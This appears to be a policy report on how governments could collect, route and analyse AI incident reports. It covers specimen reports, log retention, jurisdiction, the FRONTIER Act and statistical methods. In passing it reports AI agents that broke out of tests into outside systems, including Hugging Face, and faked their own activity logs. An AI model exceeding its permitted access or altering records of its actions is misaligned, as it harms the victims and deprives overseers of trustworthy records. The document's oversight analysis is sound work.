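These lists have six main fields in common, and a developer can fill in some of them much sooner than others.

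- **System and version.** The developer can usually supply this on the first day from its logs. A user may know only the name of the app, and companies often update the model behind an app without changing its name.
- **Setting.** This covers who was using the system, for what, with which tools and safeguards. A developer knows it at once for its own tests, but may have to ask the deployer about a system in use.
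- **Timeline.** The date of discovery is always available and the date of the event usually is. A good form would also ask when the developer told those affected. With all three dates, an agency could measure the two delays in the Philadelphia case for every report. The state laws require only the date of the incident.
- **Harm.** A break-in may leave visible damage on the first day, but an illness can take weeks to confirm.
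- **Suspected cause.** This is rarely more than a guess at first. One existing classification scheme, called Goals, Methods, and Failures, has analysts mark each label as "known" or "potential", and a report could do the same.
- **Remedy.** The developer can describe its emergency measures immediately, but a lasting repair has to wait for the cause.

Some facts may not be clear when the reporter files, so CSET also recommends an independent agency to uncover them.

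### A specimen report

The sample report below is invented. A user tells a general-purpose chatbot about pain and swelling in one calf after a long flight. The chatbot suggests a muscle strain and recommends rest. The real cause is a blood clot, which later travels to the user's lung. The user's daughter tells the developer what happened.

| Field | First notice, March 24 | Update, April 14 |
|---|---|---|
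| System and version | Consumer chatbot, model version 4.1 | No change |
| Setting | Adult user at home asking about symptoms; no doctor involved | The user had mentioned the flight |
| Timeline | Conversation on March 3; complaint received on March 22 | Hospital admission on March 9 |
| Harm | Daughter reports hospital treatment for a clot in the lung; unconfirmed | Hospital letter, shared with permission, confirms the clot; user recovering |
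| Suspected cause | Potential: the answer did not mention a clot or advise urgent care | Known: version 4.1 omitted the warning in 46 of 200 repeat tests, against 4 of 200 for version 4.0. Potential: training for shorter answers |
| Remedy | Conversation and model version preserved; investigation open | Medical questions returned to version 4.0 on April 10; search for similar conversations under way |

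The developer sent the first notice two days after the complaint but three weeks after the conversation. At that point it knew of one bad answer and one unconfirmed illness. Three weeks later, it had evidence that an update had raised the rate of a dangerous omission from 2% to 23%. Other developers who were shortening their chatbots' answers could use that finding.

The update still doesn't prove that the chatbot caused the injury, because the user might have stayed at home anyway. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the EU's draft guidance on high-risk systems accepts an indirect causal link and gives an incorrect medical analysis as an example. Under a similar test, a report could be filed without establishing what the user would otherwise have done.

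### Keeping the evidence

The developer in the specimen could run its 200 tests only because it had kept the conversation and both versions of the model. A chatbot's answer can also depend on hidden instructions from the developer, documents it has retrieved and settings that control how random its answers are, so investigators need a record of those too. For an agent, they need a record of every action it took, the tools it used and any changes to its permissions. Sidhu and colleagues would add records of the organization, such as who approved a change and which safeguards were supposed to be in place. They warn that the memory systems of current agents may not allow investigators to reconstruct an incident in this way.

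Logs are useful only if nobody has altered them. The agents that breached Hugging Face faked parts of their own activity logs, so an agent should not be able to edit the only record of what it did. The federal practices of October 2026 call for tamper-resistant logs. One way to protect a log is to send each entry to a separate computer that accepts new entries but no changes. Each entry can also include a short code calculated from the previous entry, so that a later alteration causes a detectable mismatch.

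Repairs can also destroy evidence. During an investigation, Article 73 requires a developer to tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes. A developer with a dangerous fault in a live product will want to fix it right away, and it can do so without losing the evidence if it first saves an exact copy of the system and tells the authorities what it will change.

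How long logs should be kept depends on how long it takes to discover events. If Anthropic had deleted its test logs after 30 days, the record of the Philadelphia tip would have disappeared on August 17, six weeks before anyone looked. A missed tumor may take years to discover. The AI Act will require logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, and signatories of the Code of Practice must keep documentation of a serious incident for at least five years.

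Long retention reduces users' privacy. In the earlier example, a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day and makes a dangerous error in one per million. To keep 90 days of evidence about that error, the developer would have to store nine billion conversations, of which about 9,000 contained it. The rest would include details of people's illnesses, debts and marriages, which a hacker, a curious employee or a court order could expose. Removing names helps only partly. Sidhu and colleagues point to research on attacks that identify people in supposedly anonymous data.

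Developers can reduce this privacy risk by keeping some records longer than others. Logs of an agent's actions in a developer's own tests usually contain little about private individuals, so developers could keep them for years. They could delete ordinary conversations much sooner, but preserve any that a user complains about or a safety filter flags before then. A 30-day limit would have been long enough to save the conversation in the specimen, because the complaint arrived after 19 days. But if a user took two months to connect an illness with a chatbot's advice, the conversation would be lost unless the user had kept a copy.

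## Sending each report to an authority that can act, and finding the gaps

California's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of critical safety incidents, but SB 53 gives it no power to make a developer change a model. Agencies that do have power over a product may never see the report. The 2023 Stanford proposal by Guha and colleagues included routing, which means passing each report to an authority with the power and expertise to act on it. Their policy brief covers this step in a single sentence, and the value of routing depends on how an agency carries it out.

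### How routing might work

The procedure below is an illustration. Suppose on a Monday morning a hospital reports an intruder in its network, and at noon a developer reports that one of its agents left a test environment the night before.

1. **Receive.** The receiving agency numbers each report, tells the sender that it has arrived and stores the original unaltered.
2. **Merge duplicates.** Staff compare dates, network addresses and model names across recent reports. They find that an address in the hospital's logs belongs to the developer, and they link the two reports as one event.
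3. **Grade urgency.** Staff ask whether the harm is continuing, how bad it could become and who else is exposed. An agent that may still be inside a hospital's network calls for a telephone call within the hour.
4. **Find the authorities.** Staff ask who has power over the product, who has power over the person or organization responsible, and who deals with the harm. The answers may be three different bodies.
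5. **Name one lead.** One authority takes responsibility for the next action. For a live intrusion, this would probably be the police or a cybersecurity agency.
6. **Copy the others.** Each authority receives the parts of the report that it needs. A health regulator needs to know which hospital services failed, but not how the developer designed its test.
7. **Confirm acceptance.** The lead accepts or declines in writing by a deadline and gives its reasons. If it doesn't answer, the report goes back to the receiving agency.
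8. **Log what nobody accepts.** The agency records the event, the authorities it asked and the reason each one gave for declining.

A single event can produce many reports. According to Dixon and Frase, the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn from media coverage, held 2,813 reports of 547 incidents in September 2023, or about five per incident. Staff should link reports of the same event but keep every original, because a mistaken merger could hide a second event. In July 2026, five days passed between Hugging Face's disclosure and OpenAI's, and an agency that received prompt reports from both companies could have linked them sooner.

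Staff may skip the seventh step because forwarding a report feels like finishing the job. If three authorities in turn each hold a report for two weeks and then decline it, six weeks pass before anyone learns that none of them will take it. The receiving agency could ask all three at once and set a deadline of two days, but more people would then see the report. For the pathogen conversation, the agency could send a short description first and release the transcript only to the authority that accepts the case. It would also need to know whether a confidential report stays confidential after being forwarded. New York's exemption from public records law still applies when a report goes to another agency, but other governments may have no such rule.

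### Where the four example events would go

The report of the missed tumor clearly belongs with a medical device regulator. In the United States, that is the FDA, which can investigate the manufacturer. If the radiologist ignored a warning from the device, the FDA might pass part of the case to state authorities, because the hospital and the radiologist answer mostly to them. In the EU, national medical device authorities would take the lead. The authorities that enforce the AI Act would become involved if the event suggested a breach of fundamental rights, for example because the device missed tumors mainly in patients of one ethnic group.

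A report of the chatbot's wrong diagnosis is harder to assign to an authority. Both American and European law define a medical device largely by the purpose its maker intends. A chatbot that its developer advertises as a way to diagnose symptoms may therefore fall under device law, while a general assistant whose developer tells users to see a doctor probably does not, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms.

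The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising claims and enforces consumer protection law, could act if the developer had misled users about the chatbot's medical accuracy. It would have a weaker case if the answer was wrong but the developer had been candid about the chatbot's limits. The injured user could sue, but a lawsuit would not make a regulator responsible for finding out whether other users received the same advice. In the EU, the AI Office could question the developer of one of the most capable general-purpose models about a pattern of dangerous answers. The office concentrates on systemic risk, so one wrong answer would probably not interest it.

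The pathogen conversation raises separate questions about the user, the laboratory and the model. In the United States, the FBI could investigate the user if there were signs of a planned crime. The health and agriculture departments oversee laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens. No federal agency has clear power to make the developer fix the model, and the federal practices published in October 2026 are voluntary. Each agency could therefore do its job properly and still leave the model's failure uncorrected.

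The EU has a more obvious lead authority for the model, the AI Office, which can demand documents from the developer of a model with systemic risk, ask it to reduce the risk, and fine it if it refuses. But the developer need not report the conversation, because it harmed nobody and so does not count as a serious incident. The main problem in the EU is therefore that the AI Office may not learn of the event, rather than a lack of power to act on it, as in the US.

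Some of these gaps may not need a new AI law. Guha and colleagues suggest that, because people can easily strip the safeguards from some models, governments may reduce some of the danger more readily by tightening the rules for laboratories that could produce a bioweapon. However, those rules would not help other developers protect their own models.

The case of the escaped agent involves both a cyber intrusion and a developer's testing of its AI model. In the United States, the FBI can investigate the intrusion and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, can help the victim and warn others, but neither supervises how developers test their models. California has a law for frontier AI developers, but the state's emergency office decided that the Hugging Face breach fell below the law's reporting threshold. In the EU, national cybersecurity authorities could help the victim while the AI Office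 examined the developer, as it began to do with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. Lawyers still dispute whether the AI Act covers models in testing.

The authority leading the response to this event may have to change. While the agent is active, the most urgent task is to remove it from the victim's network, which suits a cybersecurity agency. Afterwards, someone has to find out why the agent left the test and whether other developers' agents could do the same. If the authorities have not agreed on a handover, the case may close when the victim's network is clean.

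| Event | Likely lead in the United States | Likely lead in the EU | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnostic device misses a tumor | FDA | National medical device authority | None in assigning the case |
| A general chatbot gives a wrong diagnosis | FTC if the developer misled users; otherwise unclear | AI Office for a pattern of errors in a model it oversees | Ordinary errors may have no lead |
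| A model gives dangerous help with a pathogen, but nobody is harmed | FBI for the user; unclear for the model | Police for the user; AI Office for the model | Power in the United States; information in the EU |
| An agent under test enters an outside company's systems | FBI for the intrusion; unclear for the developer's testing | National authorities for the intrusion; AI Office for the developer | Two kinds of expertise and a handover |

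### Why nobody acts

An unclaimed report can mean several different things, and each calls for its own remedy:

- **No authority has the power.** This is an authority gap. Lawmakers can close it by extending an existing agency's powers or, if no agency is suitable, by creating a new one.
- **An authority has the power but lacked the information.** It needs a reporting duty, a right to inspect company records or an agreement that another agency will pass reports on. A new regulator would not help.
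- **Several authorities have overlapping powers.** They need a written agreement that names a lead for each kind of event and lets one report satisfy all of them.
- **An authority has the power but lacks the expertise.** It needs specialists, whom it could hire, borrow or share with other agencies.

The specimen report about the blood clot shows why an agency needs technical expertise as well as legal power. A consumer protection lawyer could judge whether the developer's advertising was misleading, but would need a technical team to repeat the developer's tests and decide whether the new version of the chatbot was worse.

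The receiving agency needs lawyers who can check an authority's explanation against the law, because an overworked authority may say it lacks the power to act when it is only short of staff, and an ambitious one may claim a power that a court would deny it. The agency's log should also record how many reports of each kind no authority has claimed. Forty unclaimed reports about wrong diagnoses from chatbots, for example, would give lawmakers stronger evidence of a gap than a single report would, though they might still decide that private lawsuits or professional standards deal with the problem well enough.

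### The hair conditioner that lost its users' hair complaints

In 2011, the US FDA began receiving reports of hair loss from cleansing conditioners, which people use instead of shampoo, according to its *Hair Cleansing Products*. By July 7, 2016, consumers had sent it 127 reports about one brand, WEN. This was the most it had ever received about a hair cleansing product, according to an FDA notice quoted in Snopes' *FDA Investigates Complaints About WEN Hair Care Products* (2016). When the FDA inspected manufacturing and distribution facilities, it learned that the companies behind WEN had received more than 21,000 complaints.

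The companies therefore had about 165 complaints for every report the FDA had received, and no law required them to pass any on. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Building Consumer Confidence by Empowering FDA to Improve Cosmetic Safety* (2019), a staff memo for a hearing, cites a study that counted 5,144 reports to the FDA about all cosmetics from 2004 to 2016. The memo's annual figures imply a higher total, but the number of complaints about this one brand is still striking. The memo also links the 127 reports to the start of an investigation in 2014, although the FDA gave that count for July 2016.

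The FDA publicized the problem and asked doctors to tell their patients about it. By November 15, 2016, it had 1,386 reports from consumers (FDA, 2017), nearly 11 times as many as it had in July. Such a jump is stronger evidence of publicity than of a change in the product. A study that the FDA commissioned from Columbia University found abnormal hair growth cycles in mice after prolonged treatment with a WEN conditioner or another company's cleanser, but the FDA said that a firm link to hair loss needed further investigation.

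The case involved two of the problems listed above. The FDA could already act against cosmetics that were unsafe under the law, but it lacked the information in the companies' complaint files. It also lacked some of the powers it would need to follow up. FDA (2019) told Congress that it relied on companies' voluntary cooperation to see records during inspections and to start recalls. In Vivo's *FDA Cosmetics Director* reports that Linda Katz, the director of the agency's cosmetics office, argued in December 2016 that mandatory reporting could have let the agency deal with WEN sooner.

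Congress supplied the missing duties and powers in 2022. The FDA's *Modernization of Cosmetics Regulation Act of 2022 (MoCRA)* explains that the act requires companies to report serious adverse events and lets the FDA see certain safety records. The FDA can also order a recall if a company refuses to recall a cosmetic that is probably unlawful and likely to cause serious harm. The act's definition of a serious event includes significant hair loss.

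In *How FDA is Implementing Landmark Cosmetics Legislation to Positively Impact Public Health*, the FDA's chief scientist, Kozlowski, writes that reports from industry then more than tripled. This is good evidence that the reporting duty reduced the information gap, though it doesn't show that cosmetics became safer.

Kozlowski describes an effort in Congress of more than a decade, so it began before the FDA announced the 21,000 complaints. Two bills with mandatory reporting were already pending when Katz made her argument. WEN gave their supporters a concrete example, which still appeared in the House memo three years later, but it would be too much to say that WEN caused the law. Even with that example, the law came more than six years after the July 2016 count.

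AI developers may hold similar collections of complaints. A chatbot company's support desk might have hundreds of messages about bad medical advice while a regulator has two. To discover the difference, the regulator would need a rule requiring the company to forward serious complaints, or the power to look at the company's files, because its own reports would not reveal it.

### What cyber reporting costs when every agency has its own rules

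With sector intake, each regulator collects reports about its own field. A hospital reports to a health regulator and a bank to a financial one, so the people who read a report understand the business. But one event may concern many regulators, each with its own form.

American cyber reporting grew in this way. *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026), from Congress's audit agency, GAO, identifies 117 federal regulations with cybersecurity requirements, from 37 agencies. Of these, 48 require private companies to report incidents, and 27 agencies receive the reports. IT Brew's *Cyber incident reporting requirements are way too complex, federal report finds* reports 45 active reporting requirements at 22 agencies in 2023, with seven more expected. The two counts may not be comparable, so they don't prove that the number has grown, but they give no sign that it has fallen.

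In financial services alone, GAO found 15 regulations with incident reporting requirements from eight bodies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve Board. No company is necessarily subject to all 15, but the ones that apply to it may define an incident differently, count the deadline from different moments and require different facts, so it can't send every regulator the same report. Several industry representatives told GAO that duplicate reporting takes time away from responding to attacks. Companies have an interest in lighter rules, but a company that must write four reports in the first three days of a break-in will have less time to stop it.

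Fragmentation also makes reports less useful to the government. If the same intruder enters a bank, a hospital and a power company, three regulators may each record an isolated event. CISA introduced a more detailed reporting form in November 2026, partly to help it connect activity that would otherwise look like separate incidents (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). Reporters use the form to describe an attacker's behavior in the terms of MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalog of hacking methods, so staff can compare reports directly.

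Congress tried to improve reporting with the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). Once a final rule puts it into effect, covered organizations will have 72 hours to report a significant cyber incident to CISA and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. CISA would become the central recipient of reports from 16 sectors, but existing regulators would keep their own requirements.

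CISA's draft rule is meant to avoid duplicate reports through agreements between CISA and other regulators, which Cybersecurity Dive describes as reciprocity agreements. A bank would not have to report again if it had already sent its regulator a substantially similar report and that regulator had an agreement to share it with CISA on time. For this to work, the regulators must ask for similar enough information, accept similar deadlines and build a way to exchange reports. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* reports that the Department of Homeland Security, which includes CISA, told auditors it was having difficulty both harmonizing the requirements and sharing reports efficiently.

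The rule is also late. CISA published a draft in April 2024 but missed its legal deadline of October 2025 to finish it. It held public meetings in June 2026 to hear more views (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026, *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*). It sent the final version to the White House on October 1, and the review was still pending on November 10, more than four and a half years after the law passed. Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

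Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said in September that officials had paid "a lot of attention" to fitting the rule into existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). Outsiders could not check this because the government had not published the final text. *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, from the law firm Wiley, still listed harmonization and the overall burden among the issues that companies might raise with the White House.

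CIRCIA's long delay is a warning for AI. The government is trying to persuade dozens of established programs to accept a common report after each has written its own rules and trained its own staff. AI has far fewer reporting programs to reconcile, so agencies could agree on common fields much more easily now than after each has designed its own form.

### One office, many offices or a federation

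A central intake office would receive every AI report and route it to the responsible agency. A user harmed by a chatbot would not have to work out whether that was the FTC or the FDA, and the office could link a victim's report to a developer's. Central intake would also require fewer agreements between agencies. To share reports directly with one another, 27 agencies would need 351 separate agreements, compared with 27 if each shared with the central office.

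The central office would be a bottleneck as well. If it received 20,000 reports a year and misrouted 5% of them, 1,000 would reach the wrong authority. Its staff could not be experts in radiology, banking and biological weapons, and a single breach could expose everyone's failure reports. If a hospital that already reports device failures to the FDA had to go through a general AI office first, its reports would reach the FDA later and be handled initially by people with less expertise.

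A central intake office would leave agencies' powers where they are, so it does not require the AI super-regulator that Guha and colleagues oppose. They point to the Department of Homeland Security, which Congress formed from many existing agencies. Many people, including former officials of the department, argue that it hindered coordination. An intake office could still provoke disputes over which agency should lead, but losing the lead on one case would threaten an agency less than losing its authority.

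Dixon and Frase propose a hybrid, federated system in which a central authority sets minimum requirements and other bodies adapt them to their own fields. Without a common framework, reports are hard to compare. The two main public databases of AI incidents, for example, classify harm differently, so researchers can't easily combine them.

In a federated system, the doctor or hospital might report the missed tumor on the FDA's existing form, to which the FDA would have added a few common fields: the model and version, what it was doing, and the type of harm. The FDA would investigate as usual and send those fields to a central record. If a transport agency later reported an accident involving the same underlying image model, someone could notice the connection. Kozlowski describes a similar step the FDA has already taken within its own field, a new public dashboard that brings together all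 the adverse events reported to the agency.

A federation works less well for events that don't belong to a sector. The user of a general chatbot may not know which form to use, and the pathogen conversation has no obvious form. The best arrangement is probably a mixture. Established reporting systems, such as those for medical devices and road vehicles, could stay in place and use common fields, while a central office received all other reports and kept the log of unclaimed ones. That office would also have to check that the sector agencies shared their data, since an agency under pressure may treat a request from outside its field as optional.

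Such a mixture would suit Britain because its approach to AI relies on existing regulators. In *AI incident reporting*, a proposal for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Shaffer Shane argues that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology lacks a central, up-to-date picture of AI incidents. Some regulators would collect reports from their own fields, but he expects them to miss new kinds of harm from the most capable models. His examples include misaligned agents and harmful advice from AI companions and AI therapists, neither of which falls clearly under one regulator.

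Shaffer Shane recommends that the government begin with failures in its own use of AI, such as a system that wrongly stops someone's benefits. This is a sensible start because the government can require its own departments to report without passing a law. The government should also ask regulators and experts where the most worrying gaps are, and build a team in the department that can monitor, investigate and respond to incidents. A pilot database could start with the most urgent gap and eventually collect reports from every UK regulator. The order matters because a survey of regulators would identify the gaps they already know about, and the database might then reveal others.

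### States, the federal government and the FRONTIER Act

In the United States, the federal government and the states have different powers over the same event. If a hospital uses a chatbot to advise patients, the state may license the hospital and its doctors, a federal agency may police the developer's advertising, and California may receive safety reports from the developer. From January 2027, frontier developers could also have to report an event separately to California and New York, with different deadlines, if it meets the states' shared definition of a critical safety incident.

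A bill in Congress would replace these state duties with a federal one. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI said its agents had breached Hugging Face. Any developer that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The public could report through the same confidential channel.

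The bill borrows the term "critical safety incident" from the states but sets a lower threshold. Three of its four kinds of incident require no harm: unauthorized access to a model's weights, loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer outside a test designed to provoke deception. The Hugging Face breach would probably count as a loss of control, although the bill doesn't define that phrase. The bill would still not require anyone to report the missed tumor, the chatbot's wrong diagnosis or the pathogen conversation. The new office would therefore be a central place to report frontier developers' most alarming failures, but reports of other events would still need a recipient.

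The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding in writing that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. No federal agency clearly has this power today. The first order could last 45 days and a final one 90, with renewal only after a new finding. The bill's threshold for a catastrophe is about as high as the one in California's law, so the power would not help with most adverse events.

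The bill does little to ensure that a report leads to the use of this power. Companies that assess the roughly five largest developers would have to refer a catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours, but the under secretary would have no matching duty to refer reports from other frontier developers. The bill also gives the office no money and no power to demand documents or testimony, so it might receive a three-sentence report of an escaped agent and have no way to learn more. Congress could correct much of this by giving the office investigators, a budget and a duty to refer urgent cases. It should also settle in advance how Commerce would work with CISA and the FBI, which would probably be dealing with the victim at the same time.

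The strongest case for overriding the state laws comes from cybersecurity. A developer would write one report under one definition during an emergency, and a federal office would see events from every state together. The bill would override the incident reporting rules in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. States could still regulate the organizations that use AI, but they would lose a source of information about the models behind the products they regulate. New York's law avoids this by requiring a copy of any report filed under a federal standard. Congress could keep a single filing and still require Commerce to send copies to affected states, with the same limits on disclosure.

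The bill could also leave developers with no reporting duty at all. As introduced, it has no clause that would restore the state laws if a court struck down the federal requirements.

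## Drawing reliable conclusions from reports

Suppose an agency receives 50 reports of harmful medical advice from chatbots in one year and 150 the next. Chatbots may have become more dangerous, but the count depends on three quantities:

reports = use × harm per use × share of harmful events that someone reports

Suppose that in the first year people held 100 million health conversations with chatbots, 10 in every million caused harm, and 5% of the harmful ones were reported. That gives 1,000 harmful conversations and 50 reports. In the second year, the number of conversations triples, better training halves the harm rate to 5 per million, and news coverage doubles the reported share to 10%. That gives 1,500 harmful conversations and 150 reports. An agency that has only the reports would see that they tripled, but not that total harm rose by half or that each conversation became half as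 risky. It also needs a denominator, which here is the number of conversations.

Publicity can change the reported share quickly, as it probably did when the FDA publicized the complaints about WEN conditioners. The share also depends on how carefully a company looks for incidents. Suppose two developers' agents each escape from tests 100 times. One developer reviews its logs closely and finds 90 escapes, the other rarely looks and finds 10, and both report all they find. A ranking based on these reports would make the careless developer look nine times safer. An agency could guard against this by asking each developer what share of its agents' runs it reviews.

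### Comparing reports with other reports

Drug regulators often lack good figures on how many people take a medicine, so their analysts compare reports with other reports. One common measure is the proportional reporting ratio, which is the share of a product's reports that concern a particular problem, divided by the same share for all other products. The figures below are invented.

| | Reports of wrong drug doses | All reports | Share of reports | Health conversations | Dose reports per million conversations |
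|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 40 | 800 | 5% | 200 million | 0.2 |
| All other models | 60 | 6,000 | 1% | 100 million | 0.6 |

The ratio for model X is 0.05 / 0.01 = 5. A widely used rule of thumb in drug safety treats a ratio as a signal, meaning a pattern that calls for investigation, if it is at least 2, is based on at least three cases, and is unlikely to be explained by chance. Model X meets all three conditions easily. With these numbers, chance variation alone would leave the ratio between about 3.4 and 7.4.

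Yet model X has one-third as many dose reports per conversation as the other models, so by that measure it is safer. Both results can be true because dose errors make up a large share of the reports about model X, but people rarely report anything about it. It receives 4 reports of any kind per million health conversations, while the others receive 60.

Regulators can't tell from the ratio how often model X gives a wrong dose, or whether it does so more often than competing models. The ratio can also change for irrelevant reasons. If model X's users sent in another 3,200 complaints about billing, dose errors would fall to 1% of its reports and the signal would disappear, even though the model's advice hadn't changed.

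The rate per conversation has a different weakness, because it is a fair comparison only if people report the same share of errors for every model. Suppose model X's users report one harmful dose error in 20 and users of other models report one in five. The true rates would then be 4 per million for model X and 3 per million for the others, so model X would be more dangerous. The denominator may also be too broad, since many health conversations never mention a drug. Counting only conversations about doses would allow a better comparison.

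An analyst who finds a ratio of 5 should therefore read the 40 reports before drawing any conclusion about safety. If 30 of them describe the same confusion between milligrams and micrograms, the developer has a problem to fix, even if model X is the safest model.

### Correcting for use

Two papers from 2026 tried to separate harm from use in real data on AI. Both had to estimate at least some of the figures that a good reporting system would collect.

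*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, in conversations where American users sought support. No public source counts these conversations, so the paper starts from OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of its users in a given week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It combines this with estimates of how many Americans use chatbots and with OpenAI's figures on how often its models gave an undesired response.

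They estimated that conversations of this kind rose from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, and harmful ones from 2.4 million to 4 million. The harmful share therefore fell from 60% to about 33%. They classed the trend as "mitigating", meaning that more people are exposed but each exposure carries less risk. They had only medium confidence in this classification. In a simulation that allowed for errors in the estimates, 59% of the runs gave that result, 32% gave no clear answer and 10% suggested that the risk per conversation was rising too.

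The evidence that risk fell comes almost entirely from OpenAI's assessment of its own models. An error in the number of users would mostly cancel out, because it would affect the estimates of both harm and use, and one is divided by the other. But Mengesha and colleagues took the share of conversations that were harmful from OpenAI's tests and applied it to every company's chatbots. OpenAI ran those tests on conversations that it described as challenging, so 60% may well overstate how often ordinary conversations went wrong. Even if risk did fall, there were 1.6 million more harmful conversations in 2025 than in 2024, so a regulator would still have reason for concern.

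The analysts could not use the method to classify the trend in cyberattacks or in deepfake scams, because attackers don't announce their attempts and failed attacks usually go unreported.

The data on driverless cars are better, because California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) divided incidents from a news-based database by those miles. The number of incidents was almost flat from late 2020 to late 2024, while the rate per mile declined. They took this to mean that growth in driving, rather than rising danger, explained the number of incidents. But if the true rate had not changed, chance would produce a trend at least this strong about 27% of the time, so the data are consistent with the cars becoming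 safer but don't establish that they did.

Nobody has a count of how often people use tools for making deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video. Abraham and colleagues instead adjusted incident counts for the popularity of eight open-source deepfake tools, measured by the stars that GitHub users give to software projects they like. They also adjusted for publicity using Google search data. Raw incident counts surged in 2023, but the adjusted series jumped in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months of data. The result held when they changed how quickly older stars lost weight, which is some reassurance about the calculation. But stars measure interest among people who follow software projects, so they can miss heavy use by, for example, a fraudster who makes thousands of fakes with a tool and never gives it a star.

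### What news-based databases can support

Both papers drew on the AI Incident Database, which relies on volunteers to submit incidents and human editors to check them. Mengesha and colleagues also used the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which collects news stories automatically and uses language models to sort them. In 2026 the database contained 1,460 incidents, while the monitor contained 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. The totals differ partly because the two are built differently.

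The OECD monitor groups articles within a rolling four-day window. If a newspaper reports a death in March and another covers the lawsuit in June, the monitor may record two incidents. It also picks up general articles about a type of harm. Mengesha and colleagues found 77 entries for 2025 that matched their question about self-harm. After they removed duplicates and general articles, three individual cases remained.

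The AI Incident Database has fewer duplicates, but an entry can represent one person or thousands. Its 12 matching entries for 2025 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful events, nearly all of them from two entries that summarized a wider problem. The database also relies on 123 named contributors for 84% of its submissions, so if a few of them changed their reporting habits, the effect could be mistaken for a change in AI.

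Events reach either database only if somebody notices the harm, recognizes that AI was involved and tells a journalist or another source that the database follows. A chatbot's shocking answer to an English-speaking user is therefore much more likely to be recorded than a tumor missed at one hospital.

To measure how much this selection matters, Abraham and colleagues compared the AI Incident Database's entries on self-driving cars with California's mandatory collision reports from January 2019 to February 2025. The database recorded between zero and four incidents a month, and the state between zero and 22. The correlation between the two series was 0.123, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they rose and fell together perfectly. Allowing for delays in news coverage barely raised the correlation. When the researchers used the same rules to sort each month in both series into phases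 such as "rapid expansion," the phases matched 15.3% of the time, against 9.7% expected by chance.

Part of the mismatch arises because the database includes some crashes outside California and some involving Teslas with a human supervising. Even so, it would be unwise to infer a trend in danger from news-based counts alone. News-based databases are much better as a source of cases. Abraham and colleagues worked out from individual entries when Waymo and Cruise began driving in California and when Cruise stopped, which helped explain the changes in the state's figures. The databases can also provide a minimum, since the true number of harmful events is at least the number of distinct, genuine cases on record.

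Readers often want more than that. In 2026 the AI Incident Database called deepfake fraud "a default business model" in a blog post. Four days later, as Abraham and colleagues recount, a *Guardian* headline attributed a similar conclusion to a "study".

### Estimating what nobody reported

An agency with two separate lists of events can use the overlap between them to roughly estimate how many events are missing from both. Ecologists developed this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. For example, they catch and mark some fish, release them, and later check how many fish in a second catch have marks.

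Suppose developers report 120 intrusions by AI agents in a year, the public reports 80, and 16 intrusions are on both lists. Public reports covered 16 of the 120 events that developers reported, or 13.3%. If they covered the same share of all events, the total is 80 × 120 / 16, or 600. The agency has received reports of 184 different events, so about 416 went unreported. Because the overlap is only 16, the estimated total has a range of roughly 350 to 800 from chance alone.

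The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that being on one list makes an event neither more nor less likely to be on the other. This is rarely true of accidents. Severe events attract attention from both developers and the public, so the lists overlap more and the estimate is too low. The next table shows how large the error can be. Its lists are independent among severe events and among mild ones, but both include severe events far more often.

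| | All events | Developer reports | Public reports | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 200 | 75 | 40 | 15 |
| Mild | 1,800 | 45 | 40 | 1 |
| Total | 2,000 | 120 | 80 | 16 |

The two lists and their overlap have the same totals as before, so the formula still gives 600, but the true number is 2,000. Applying the formula separately to severe and mild events would give the right answer, but an estimate based on a single shared mild event would be very unreliable in practice.

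The estimate can also be too high. If developers settle complaints quickly and the people affected then see no reason to tell the agency, fewer events will be on both lists. An overlap of 8 would double the estimate to 1,200. Poor matching also inflates the estimate, because staff who miss that two reports describe the same event will undercount the overlap.

A case from September 2026 shows how hard these conditions are to meet. While OpenAI was reviewing its agents' unexpected activity online, Transluce, an AI research lab, investigated independently. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that Transluce found new details of known visits and further activity on other government sites. Transluce could not clearly attribute some of that activity to OpenAI, so nobody could be certain whether those events belonged on the company's list.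 Transluce also passed findings to OpenAI. If the company adds an event to its list because an outside group reported it, the lists are no longer independent and the estimate will be too low.

A third list, such as reports from victims, would let analysts test some of these assumptions. Adding lists would not help with events that only one party can see. For example, the public could not have reported the conversation about the pathogen, so an estimate based on public and developer reports would leave out such events. Capture-recapture is best used to find out whether an agency is missing a few events or most of them.

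### Sorting tens of thousands of events

Agencies also need to sort reports by urgency (triage) before anyone investigates them. The figure of tens of thousands of incidents under investigation in September 2026 originated in an Axios article by Mills, who attributed it to unnamed sources.

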